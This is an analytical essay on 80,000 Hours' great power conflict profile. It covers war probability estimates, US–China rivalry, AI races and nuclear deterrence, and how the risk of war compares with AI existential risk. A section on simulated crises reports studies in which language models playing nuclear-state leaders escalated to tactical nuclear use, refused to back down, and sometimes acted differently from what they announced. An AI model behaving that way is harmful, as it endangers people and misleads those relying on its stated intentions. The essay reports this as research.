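# 80,000 Hours' great power conflict profile and what it implies for AI careers

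## The profile, its place in the ranking and its estimate of how likely war is

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its advice starts with which problem to work on, and it keeps a public ranking of global problems, with a long article, or "profile", on each. It ranks problems by scale (how much harm a problem does or threatens), neglectedness (how few people already work on it) and solvability (how much extra work would help). Neglectedness matters because the first people into a field tend to take the best opportunities, so the thousandth researcher usually adds less than the tenth did. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* says that the staff also give great weight to existential catastrophe (human extinction, or permanent and severe damage to humanity's long-term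 prospects), and that they are "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong somewhere.

Stephen Clare wrote *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours' profile on war between major states. He had earlier written the *Great power conflict report*, a guide for donors, at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In that report, he estimated the chance of a war on the scale of World War II at about one in three over the next hundred years. He has also worked at the Forethought Foundation, which supported research on global priorities, and he now oversees research processes and programmes at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

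Clare defines a great power as a country whose foreign policy strongly shapes world events with long-lasting effects. He counts four: the United States, China, Russia and India. He leaves out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the European states for practical reasons, since he thinks the four are much more likely to affect the long-term future. He defines a great power war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the four on each side. A few days of fighting at sea could meet this low threshold, and Clare stresses that "World War III" means something far larger and much less likely.

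### Its place in the ranking

Before 2023, 80,000 Hours listed great power conflict only as a potential highest priority, a label for problems that looked important but its staff had not studied enough to rank. Clare's profile moved it up to "recommended" in July 2023. At the time, the profile described the problem as, all else equal, "less pressing than our highest priority areas", mainly because more people already worked on it and it seemed harder to solve.

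In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a shift towards AI in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people do. The staff thought it could plausibly arrive by 2030 (since January 2026 they have written "within the next decade"). They planned to do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AGI, and to ask how much any new piece of work would help make AI go better.

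The updated list followed in June. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that the staff merged their separate categories into one ranking and placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top. They also folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict because they considered nuclear risks a major part of the most worrying wars. The entry now covers more than it did in 2023, so its old and new ranks aren't fully comparable.

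Great power conflict ranked fifth on 80,000 Hours' list when Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January. It ranked behind power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and a group of "emerging challenges", such as the moral status of digital minds, and ahead of factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. 80,000 Hours' live list had the same order in March 2026.

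By December 2025 Clare's profile, then titled *Great power war*, also had new passages on AI and no longer included the old reservation in its verdict. It described great power war as "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems". His estimate is still about one in three, as it was in 2023, and is still based on forecasts from March and June of that year. He now argues that competition over AI makes war more likely, so one would expect him to have raised the estimate or explained why it hasn't changed, but he does neither.

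### From two wars a century to one in three

80,000 Hours bases its estimate on the past 500 years, which saw about two great power wars per century, or a risk of 2% a year. If that risk is constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through *n* years without a war is 0.98 to the power *n*. For the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 this comes to 0.21, so the chance of at least one war is 79%, which Clare rounds to 80%. The same formula gives only a 20% chance of the 80 years of great power peace since 1945.

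A one-in-five outcome is surprising, but not enough to reject the model. The count of these wars is also uncertain. Clare compared seven studies of them and found an average of 1.5 per century. At that rate, the chance of war by 2100 is 69% and the chance of the long peace is 30%.

Scholars disagree about what the long peace means. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that chance could easily have produced it, and Aaron Clauset came to a similar view in 2018 from the statistics of wars between states. Braumoeller measured how often pairs of states with some reason to fight exchanged fire. He found the Cold War more violent than any period since 1800 apart from the world wars, with a drop only around 2000. Steven Pinker and others see a real fall, which they attribute to nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, the growth of trade and international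 institutions. Democracy cannot explain why the Cold War stayed cold, since the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and it offers little comfort about China or Russia today. Deterrence is the better candidate, and most specialists accept that it makes war between two nuclear states much less likely, although India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999. A flaw in Braumoeller's data also strengthens his opponents' case. The standard dataset lists only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, so he was comparing one unusually calm continent with the whole of the later world. Still, wars of this size are so rare that 80 years of data cannot settle the disagreement.

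To illustrate how far the peace should lower the estimate, suppose the risk either is still 2% a year or fell by four-fifths after 1945, to 0.4%. Suppose also that each possibility starts with an even chance, though these odds are invented.

- If the risk is still 2%, the chance of 80 peaceful years was 20%. If it fell to 0.4%, the chance was 73%.
- The peace therefore favours the lower risk by 73 to 20, and belief in the higher one drops from 50% to 21%.
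- The average risk for the coming year drops from 1.2% to about 0.7%.
- The chance of a war within 77 years drops from 53% to 38%.

That is a substantial cut, and it leaves a great deal of risk.

Clare's own calculation works the same way. He began with a 65% probability that the risk of war had stayed constant and a 35% probability that it had fallen by four-fifths. Taking account of 77 years of peace reversed the two weights and gave a 45% chance of a great power war before 2100. He also tried starting with 80% on constant risk, which gives a 55% chance of war, and with 40%, which gives 35%. The result also depends on the assumed size of the fall, which is a matter of judgement. With a fall of 95% instead of four-fifths, and everything else unchanged, the 45% chance drops to 29%.

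He then writes, mistakenly, that if the probability is constant over time, 45% by 2100 means 22% by 2050. A constant annual risk that amounts to 45% over 77 years gives 1 − 0.55^(27/77), or about 19%, over the first 27. The 22% still looks sound, because it probably comes from the mixture of the two hypotheses, which gives 21% over 27 years and 22% over 28. The mixture puts more of the risk early, because if the risk is still high, war will tend to come soon.

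The three-point difference hardly matters. Clare's published forecast for the same period is further from that 22%, at about 30% in his footnote and "one-in-three" in his main text. He calls anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. No calculation connects the 22% to his forecast, so the reader has to take the difference as a judgement, presumably based on his reading of present-day rivalries.

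A more serious mismatch is that the base rate and the forecast count different kinds of war. The two wars per century are what the political scientist Jack Levy called general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths *per million* of population. Clare's forecast requires only 1,000 battle deaths in total. General wars are a small subset of the wars that would meet his definition, so in this respect the base rate is too low for his forecast.

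Under the looser definition, the long peace may also include one or two great power wars. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea until 1953, and China and India fought a border war in 1962, though it is debatable whether either was then a great power. If only Korea counts, the rate is one war in about 80 years, or 1.25% a year, which implies a 29% chance of another in the 27 years to 2050. If both count, the chance is about 50%. A rate based on one or two events is unreliable, but it does suggest that 30% is reasonable for the kind of war Clare defines, and that his supporting calculation is mostly about a different and much bigger kind.

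### Why the United States and China worry Clare most

A war could start by accident. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear weapons. The reconnaissance pilot turned back in time. Most wars, however, have begun because a leader chose to fight. 80,000 Hours explains that choice using five causes of war from the economist Chris Blattman's *Why We Fight* (2022). Leaders may gain from a war while others suffer the losses (unchecked interests). They may want something like revenge, honour or status (intangible incentives). They may not know how strong a rival is and fight because it might be bluffing (uncertainty), or they may misjudge its strength or resolve (misperceptions). And a deal that suits both sides today may not survive a shift in power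 (commitment problems).

Clare puts the commitment problem at the core of relations between the United States and China. In a made-up example, two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 5 in a war, whoever won. The established power would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only 40% in ten years. Fighting now is therefore worth 55 to it (60 minus the 5 lost). In ten years the rising state could get 55 by fighting, so it will accept no less, leaving the established power with 45 at most. Both would be better off than in a war today if the rising state promised to leave its rival 60 for good, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The established power may therefore prefer a preventive war, started to stop the other from gaining the advantage. A race for powerful AI could create the same fear much faster.

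In *Destined for War*, Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one and found that 12 ended in war. Clare notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect, and that the result depends heavily on what counts as a case.

The argument also depends on China continuing to catch up, and that premise has weakened since 2023. Clare writes that China's economy is growing faster than America's and is by some measures already larger. In *Welcome to 2036*, the Atlantic Council survey report by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), the economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin write that American output at market prices was still $10 trillion ahead in 2024. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates China would not catch up until 2041. Bloomberg's economists have moved their estimate from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. A slower shift gives Washington less reason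 to fear the future, but it doesn't remove the problem. Whichever side expects to be weaker later has a motive to fight early, and China's leaders could have that motive too if they thought their country's power was peaking.

The rivalry between the United States and China could turn into a war over Taiwan. Both powers value the island's location and technology industries, but they could in principle bargain over these. The intangible incentives are harder to compromise on. Clare writes that the United States sees Taiwan as a matter of democratic ideals and of its reputation for defending its allies, while China sees it as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustices.

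### What forecasters and experts expect

Clare checks his estimate against Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions and gives more weight to those with good records. His figures date from 2023, and some have since changed. He reports a forecast of 17% for Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). That forecast was 9% in December 2024 and 15% in November 2025, with 575 forecasters taking part. Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...* has a much lower threshold, 100 deaths by mid-century, and its forecast was 44.5% in January 2025.

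| Event | Before | Estimate | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any great power war (1,000 battle deaths in a year) | 2050 | about 30% | 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| World War III (over 10 million deaths) | 2050 | 20% | March 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| US–Russia war (1,000 battle deaths) | 2050 | 20% | June 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| China–India war | 2035 | 19% | June 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
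| China–Taiwan conflict (100 deaths) | 2050 | 68% | June 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| US–China war (1,000 battle deaths) | 2035 | 17% | June 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| The same | 2035 | 9% | December 2024 | Metaculus |
| The same | 2035 | 15% | November 2025 | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL |
| US–China conflict (100 deaths) | 2050 | 44.5% | January 2025 | Metaculus |

The forecast fell from 17% in June 2023 to 15% in November 2025, but the deadline was then two and a half years closer. Spread over the time remaining, the risk rose from about 1.6% a year to about 1.8%, so the forecasters had, if anything, become a little more worried. Their forecast for a US–China war before 2050 was also 15%, which would mean no risk at all between 2035 and 2050. Only 60 people had answered that question, so it deserves little weight.

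The 2023 forecasts for the three pairs of countries provide another check on Clare's one in three. If the three wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.81, or 46%, even though two of the forecasts stop at 2035. But they are not independent, since the same crisis could draw in several powers. At the extreme, if any one of the wars always meant all three, the combined chance would be no more than 20%, the largest of the three forecasts. Clare's 30% is between these two figures.

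Experts seem more pessimistic, at least in the survey that Aylward and colleagues ran in November and December 2025. Of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. More than 40% expected another world war, and 43% of that group thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had thought an invasion 55% likely, all 447 might have said they expected one. The trend over three years is more informative than the level. An attempt to seize Taiwan also would not by itself be a war with the United States.

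Clare distrusts expert surveys. He cites one in which 50 experts gave a median of 10% for a US–China war within 20 years, but sets it aside because its organisers didn't publish the experts' names, their records, or exact criteria for what would count as a war. The Atlantic Council's questions also lack exact criteria.

Views of the near term are calmer. In January 2026 the retired general Charles Hooper thought a major war unlikely for now, though he expected tensions to stay high (Hooper (2026), in *How Likely Is a War With China?*, a video for the Carnegie Endowment). In *Surveying the Experts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, specialists split almost evenly over whether relations in 2026 would become more hostile, more cooperative or stay the same. Only about 8% expected a drastic change either way.

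By October American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption campaigns have disrupted, and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. Another victory for the Democratic Progressive Party, which leans towards independence, could make China more likely to use force afterwards. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026), published by the Institute for the Study of War, reports that the party then made large gains in local elections but failed to unseat the opposition in key cities. These developments make little difference to a forecast that runs to 2050. Clare's 30% implies a risk of about 1.3% a year, so two years without war would lower the forecast by less than three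 percentage points.

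## How AI could make a great power war more likely or more destructive

AI played a small part in the 2023 profile. In his July 2023 summary, Clare mentioned AI as a military technology that people could help make safer, as a separate risk that might be a better use of their time, and as a subject that too few foreign policy experts understood. The argument that competition over AI makes war more likely came later. 80,000 Hours did not mention it when announcing its new ranking in June 2025, but a footnote on AI refers to Joe Biden as the former president, so at least that part dates from after 20 January 2025. The rewrite was probably part of the organisation's shift towards AGI in April 2025.

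### An AI race can do harm without a war

International tension, which Clare defines as a shared worry that conflict is near, can do damage even without a war. He calls it an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse. His example is the Cold War, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against bioweapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In an AI race, governments that expect a powerful system to give them an advantage have a reason to hurry, and they may cut safety testing to save time. An unsafe system could then cause a catastrophe while the countries were still at peace.

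Experts disagree about whether speed is the problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes both views. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems get stronger. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period before AGI in which each government has to guess what the other has. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten this period. But her remedy depends on openness, and a racing state has good reasons to hide both its successes and its failures. Brundage's view therefore seems safer to plan around on this point.

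Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the military side of this competition is "clearly not an arms race". Scholars use that term for abnormally high military spending driven by a rival's spending, as when countries competed to build battleships in the early twentieth century. Bloomberg found that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget. Scharre sees a contest over who learns to use the technology well. If American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones but the American military is at least five years behind the labs, the labs' lead gives that military very little advantage in battle.

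His point is about military budgets, so it doesn't weaken Brundage's worry about companies. It does more to weaken the idea that whoever trains the best model will soon have the best army, and the argument that countries might go to war over AI depends heavily on that idea.

### When a state might attack to stop a rival's AI

80,000 Hours argues that a government that falls behind in AI could fear for its economy, its military strength or its influence abroad. AI that can do most jobs could make the leading country's economy grow at an unprecedented rate. AI could also help design weapons, choose targets and run supply lines, and the leader could win allies by sharing the benefits. A rival that expects this may prefer to attack before the leader gains these advantages.

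This is the commitment problem again, since nobody could hold the leader in AI to a promise not to use its new strength. In the economic version, the United States has the motive to fight early because China is catching up, but in AI the United States is ahead, so China would have that motive.

The best-known account of such a crisis is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They think AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task could give one state "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear weapons usable, or a "strategic monopoly", which would neutralise those weapons too. They note that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet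 Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these precedents show that people consider preventive war more readily than they start one.

Attacking the leader would make sense for a rival only if the leader's advantage would be large and lasting, the rival foresaw it, an attack could prevent it, and no less dangerous option could.

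The arithmetic of the commitment problem gives some idea of how large the shift in power would have to be. In the earlier example, the established power gained by fighting early because its odds were due to fall by 20 points, while the two sides would together lose only 10. More generally, in this simple model, no peaceful bargain can match an early war for the declining state if the expected shift is bigger than the two sides' combined loss. If AI were going to move the odds by 60 points, the declining state would do better to fight early even if each side lost 25. But no shift is large enough once the combined loss reaches 100, the value of everything in dispute, as it would in a nuclear war.

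The advantage would also have to last. Scharre's gap of six to twelve months is short, and he notes that new algorithms are hard to keep secret. But *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once AI automates scientific research, military technology will improve much faster. A lead of a few months could then matter as much as a lead of many years does today. The case for fearing a preventive war over AI probably depends mainly on the pace of change. It is strong if research speeds up tenfold, but weak if AI spreads through armies at the pace of earlier technologies.

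Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs matter more than the truth, because a government that thinks its rival is about to have a decisive AI weapon may attack even if such a weapon is impossible. Uncertainty could lead a government to attack a project that would have failed. It could equally lead a government to miss a real breakthrough, because the training run that produces it may look like any other from outside.

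Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to try sabotage before open war. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would make a bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They think the AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

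Under MAIM, destroying a data centre may only delay the project, because copies of the model stored elsewhere and the researchers' knowledge would survive. Hacking and other easier forms of sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to them, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would make it dangerously unstable. MAIM might prevent a race while it worked, but its failure could lead directly to war.

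A country that is behind also has safer choices than attacking. China can try to catch up, steal what it needs or bargain for a share of the benefits. Mueller writes that the leading country can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology so that attacking looks worse than waiting. Threatening to retaliate is the weakest of these options against sabotage, because the victim may never be sure who did it.

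Most of these conditions seem unlikely to hold at the same time in the next few years. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Hendrycks and his co-authors see threats of attack as normal between AI powers, while the RAND researchers expect the usual reasons for restraint to hold. They disagree partly about how powerful AI will become, which studies of past wars can't settle.

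### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The reasoning above assumes that nuclear retaliation is certain. AI that could track or disable a rival's nuclear forces would make it less certain, and Clare calls even having this ability highly destabilising. 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, covers three ways AI might prevent retaliation. It could find all of an enemy's weapons so that one strike could destroy them, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or improve missile defences enough to stop any weapons that survived.

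An attacker that destroys nearly all of an enemy's weapons could still face retaliation from the rest. Suppose it must destroy 100 mobile launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives to fire back. Submarines make the task harder still. The odds are different for an attack on the command network, because one success might prevent many weapons from being launched.

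The political scientist James Fearon thinks neither route will work against a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Scharre also considers a disarming strike "super unlikely". AI much more capable than today's might still bring surprises, but a leader would have to risk the country on an untested plan.

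Scharre is more concerned about the defender's fear of being vulnerable. A government that merely suspects its weapons are vulnerable may build more of them or prepare to launch at the first warning, so AI could prompt either response even if it never locates a submarine. He thinks China's recent nuclear build-up is partly a response to American drones, satellites and other technology. The United States may then want enough weapons to face Russia and China together, which would give those two countries a reason to build more.

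### Faster fighting and AI in nuclear command

Clare also warns that AI could speed up combat until people have no time to step in and negotiate. Scharre compares this to the stock market, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but two armies at war have no similar way to pause the fighting. A commander who distrusts automation may still adopt it because the enemy's machines react faster.

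Scharre expects more drones with somewhat more autonomy over the next five to ten years, small swarms in 15 to 20 years, and fighting too fast for human control only in 30 or 40. He makes an exception for cyberwar, where software meets no physical obstacles. Missiles still need time to fly, so he thinks an exchange of them would take hours, and a ground invasion would take at least days. His dates reflect how slowly armies change, so the rapid progress of AI models is only a partial reason to shorten them. A big war could bring these changes much sooner, because armies learn what works by fighting.

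A nearer-term risk is an accidental collision between drones or robot boats in the South China Sea or near Taiwan. Scharre doubts that this would cause a full-scale war unless one side's leaders wanted a pretext. But it would strain an already tense relationship, and leaders might feel they had to respond to look strong.

Nuclear commanders already have only minutes to make a decision. The weapons must always fire on a valid order and never fire without one, and a safeguard against one failure tends to make the other more likely. AI might help prevent both failures by spotting threats earlier and checking warnings against other evidence. Scharre thinks it could be useful for tracking mobile launchers, and in a system built only to generate arguments that an alarm is false. He would not trust AI to estimate whether an attack is under way, because there are no real surprise nuclear attacks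 to train it on and no way to test whether its answers are right.

Scharre illustrates the danger with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screens showed five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the warning system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction; the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Scharre's interviewer suggested that a modern language model might reason just as well. Scharre replied that it would have to do so reliably, in situations unlike anything in its training.

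Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to join them. According to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a senior official in the Trump administration also endorsed human control, and some experts believe that Russia and China already use AI in their command systems and that the United States will have to follow.

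These positions are compatible, which weakens the commitment. A president can make the final decision alone and still rely on AI for the warning, the assessment and the list of options. Outsiders also cannot verify the commitment. They can count missile silos from space, but they would have to inspect a rival's most secret software to know what part AI plays in a launch. Scharre argues that a state which considers automated launch foolish will avoid it whatever others do, so the promise has some value even without inspections.

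### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has tried to find out how AI would behave if it did make such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, even when losing badly.

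Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found a similar tendency in 2024 with older models and a different design. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons.

The pattern is fairly consistent despite the small number of games. The main problem is that the games cannot show what a government would do. A model faces no consequences for losing, and it may well treat the crisis as fiction in which something dramatic is supposed to happen. It also has no cabinet, allies or generals to talk it out of a decision. The designers put it in a crisis and offered it nuclear weapons, so the 95% is not an estimate of how often real crises would go nuclear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not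 Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* criticizes this whole line of research and counts Payne's experiment as one of scores of similar projects.

The results are more useful as a warning about AI advice. If officials ask a model for options during a crisis, its tendency not to back down could affect what they consider, even though a person makes the choice. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare human teams with and without AI advice.

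### Chips, export controls and talks

The United States has a large lead in the computing power that AI depends on. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares single sites, not the two countries' total capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Despite this gap in computing power, Chinese models are only some months behind American ones.

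Part of the gap is deliberate, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Clare cites these export controls as evidence that AI is already making relations tenser. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The case for the controls is that they slow the development of Chinese military AI and make a Chinese lead less likely. They could also give American companies more time to work on safety, if they choose to use it that way. The case against the controls follows from the commitment problem. Keeping China behind makes the United States less afraid of the future, which weakens its motive for preventive war, but it has the opposite effect on China. It also makes cooperation on safety harder, because China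 has less reason to trust a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

Chip controls are better suited to slowing China's largest general models than to keeping dangerous narrow ones out of its hands. In 80,000 Hours' *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war*, Huang points out that the largest AI tools for designing biological molecules need far less computing power than the biggest language models, and that China has enough to train them. The same may be true of AI for cyberattacks. If the largest general models are what would shift the balance of power, the controls are most effective against the systems that matter most, which also gives China the most reason to fear them.

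Some controls would have less of this downside. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small hostile states, an aim the United States and China share.

Official talks have produced little beyond the nuclear statement. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi reached their agreement. A treaty limiting AI itself would be very hard to enforce because civilian and military AI are often the same technology, and inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who make this argument in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks,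 that would make military systems recognisable. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would reduce the risk of war between the United States and China only if China joined, which is unlikely while the other members refuse to sell it their best chips.

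## Whether to work on preventing war or on AI risk directly

A great power war could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours gives a lot of weight to existential catastrophe, so its comparison between war and AI depends largely on how likely a war is to cause one. Clare puts that chance at 0.05% to 2% this century, counting only catastrophes that the war itself causes.

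### From past wars to a range of 0.05% to 2%

Most wars stay small, but a few become very large. Correlates of War, the standard dataset, lists 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average was 334,000, largely because World War II killed almost 17 million. Braumoeller fitted a power law to these wars, a curve on which each tenfold rise in deaths makes a war less likely by the same factor. Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gave a chance of at least 1 in 3,300 that any given war would kill everyone.

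States have fought about one war every two years. At that rate there would be 15 wars in 30 years and 50 in a century, and Clare puts the risk of extinction from them at about 0.5% and 1.5% respectively. The count includes wars of every kind, though one that killed everyone would surely involve the great powers.

Clare thinks 1.5% is too high. To kill everyone, a war would need over 100 times the death toll of World War II, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. But the data leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough to cause extinction. And wars fought with horses and cannon are a poor guide to wars fought with nuclear or biological weapons.

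Clare's other method adds up the risks from different kinds of weapons. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next hundred years, and Clare attributes half of that, 0.005%, to great power war. He guesses that bioweapons add about the same, possibly more. He assumes another 0.005% each for AI, conventional war and weapons not yet invented. The total is 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

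The 0.005% figure for AI is an assumption, not an estimate, and it is very low given how large 80,000 Hours believes the risk from AI is. If AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the figure would mean that great power war accounts for only a thousandth of that risk.

Clare puts the chance of extinction at 0.025% to 1%. He then doubles both ends, giving 0.05% to 2%, to include wars that humanity would survive but that would change its future for the worse, for example if a victorious dictatorship used digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. He treats the two risks as roughly equal because he thinks a war that killed 800 million people is about three times as likely as one that killed 8 billion, but its long-term effects are much less certain. Given his 45% chance of a great power war before 2100, the doubled range implies that between one in 900 and one in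 22 such wars would end in existential catastrophe.

### Whether past wars can tell us this

The strongest objection is to extending the curve so far. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo notes that a power law has no upper limit. It makes going from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion as likely as going from 800 million to 8 billion, even though there aren't 80 billion people to kill. Grilo took the share of the world's population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, kept the worst tenth of the years and fitted 111 types of curve. The median of the best 100 gave an extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion per year. An earlier estimate by Clare, about 1% by 2100, works out to a yearly risk roughly two billion times higher.

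These results are stronger evidence that the extrapolation is unreliable than that the risk is tiny. When Grilo fitted a power law to the same data, he got almost exactly Clare's earlier figure. About 100 of the curves matched the record almost perfectly, yet the annual risks they implied ranged from zero to 15.7%. Even in the worst year, only 0.15% of the world's population died in this way, so the data can't show which curve is right for wars hundreds of times larger.

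Aaron Clauset told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", which applies to Clare's figure as much as to Grilo's. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues in *Extinction of the human species* that any estimate of the risk of extinction, from any cause, is deeply uncertain because extinction would take events that have been very unlikely or have never happened.

In the comments on Grilo's post, Clare agreed that his own earlier estimates were too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Grilo's figure amounts to one extinction every 15 trillion years, which Clare found hard to believe in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. Clare also argued that World War II was more than bad luck, because new weapons and globalisation had made much larger wars possible. Grilo replied that his figure was a starting point, not his best guess. He added that the share of people killed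 in conflicts has shown no clear trend since 1400, even though weapons have become far more powerful.

Clare is right that the past is a poor guide here. The same method would make AI look harmless if it used past deaths from cars and factory machines. But after publishing the profile, he gave up an estimate of about 1%, which is still the top of the profile's range for extinction. The lower part of the range is therefore easier to defend.

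### Comparing war with AI

80,000 Hours has no single figure for AI risk. Its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* collects other people's estimates, including those of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the subject informed much of the article.

| Who | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | Existential catastrophe directly from great power war | 2100 | 0.05–2% |
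| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 1% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | No date | 5% |

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that "5% is too low". Even at 5%, AI risk would be 2.5 to 100 times the direct risk from war. At the superforecasters' 1%, AI risk falls within Clare's range for war, so war could be the greater danger. The superforecasters' track records are a reason to trust them, but nobody knows how accurate their forecasts are several decades ahead. They also made these forecasts before much of the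 recent progress in AI, which 80,000 Hours thinks has probably raised the risk.

The comparison also depends on which risk a catastrophe is counted under. If a war led to the release of an AI that killed everyone, the catastrophe could count as a war risk or an AI risk. A commenter on *How bad could a war get?*, an essay by Clare and Rani Martin, asked how much risk war adds beyond AI, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, since each had its own profile. Excluding those three would leave only conventional war and future weapons, or 0.01% in Clare's lower estimate. Adding back nuclear weapons, which 80,000 Hours now treats as part of great power conflict, raises the figure to 0.02%.

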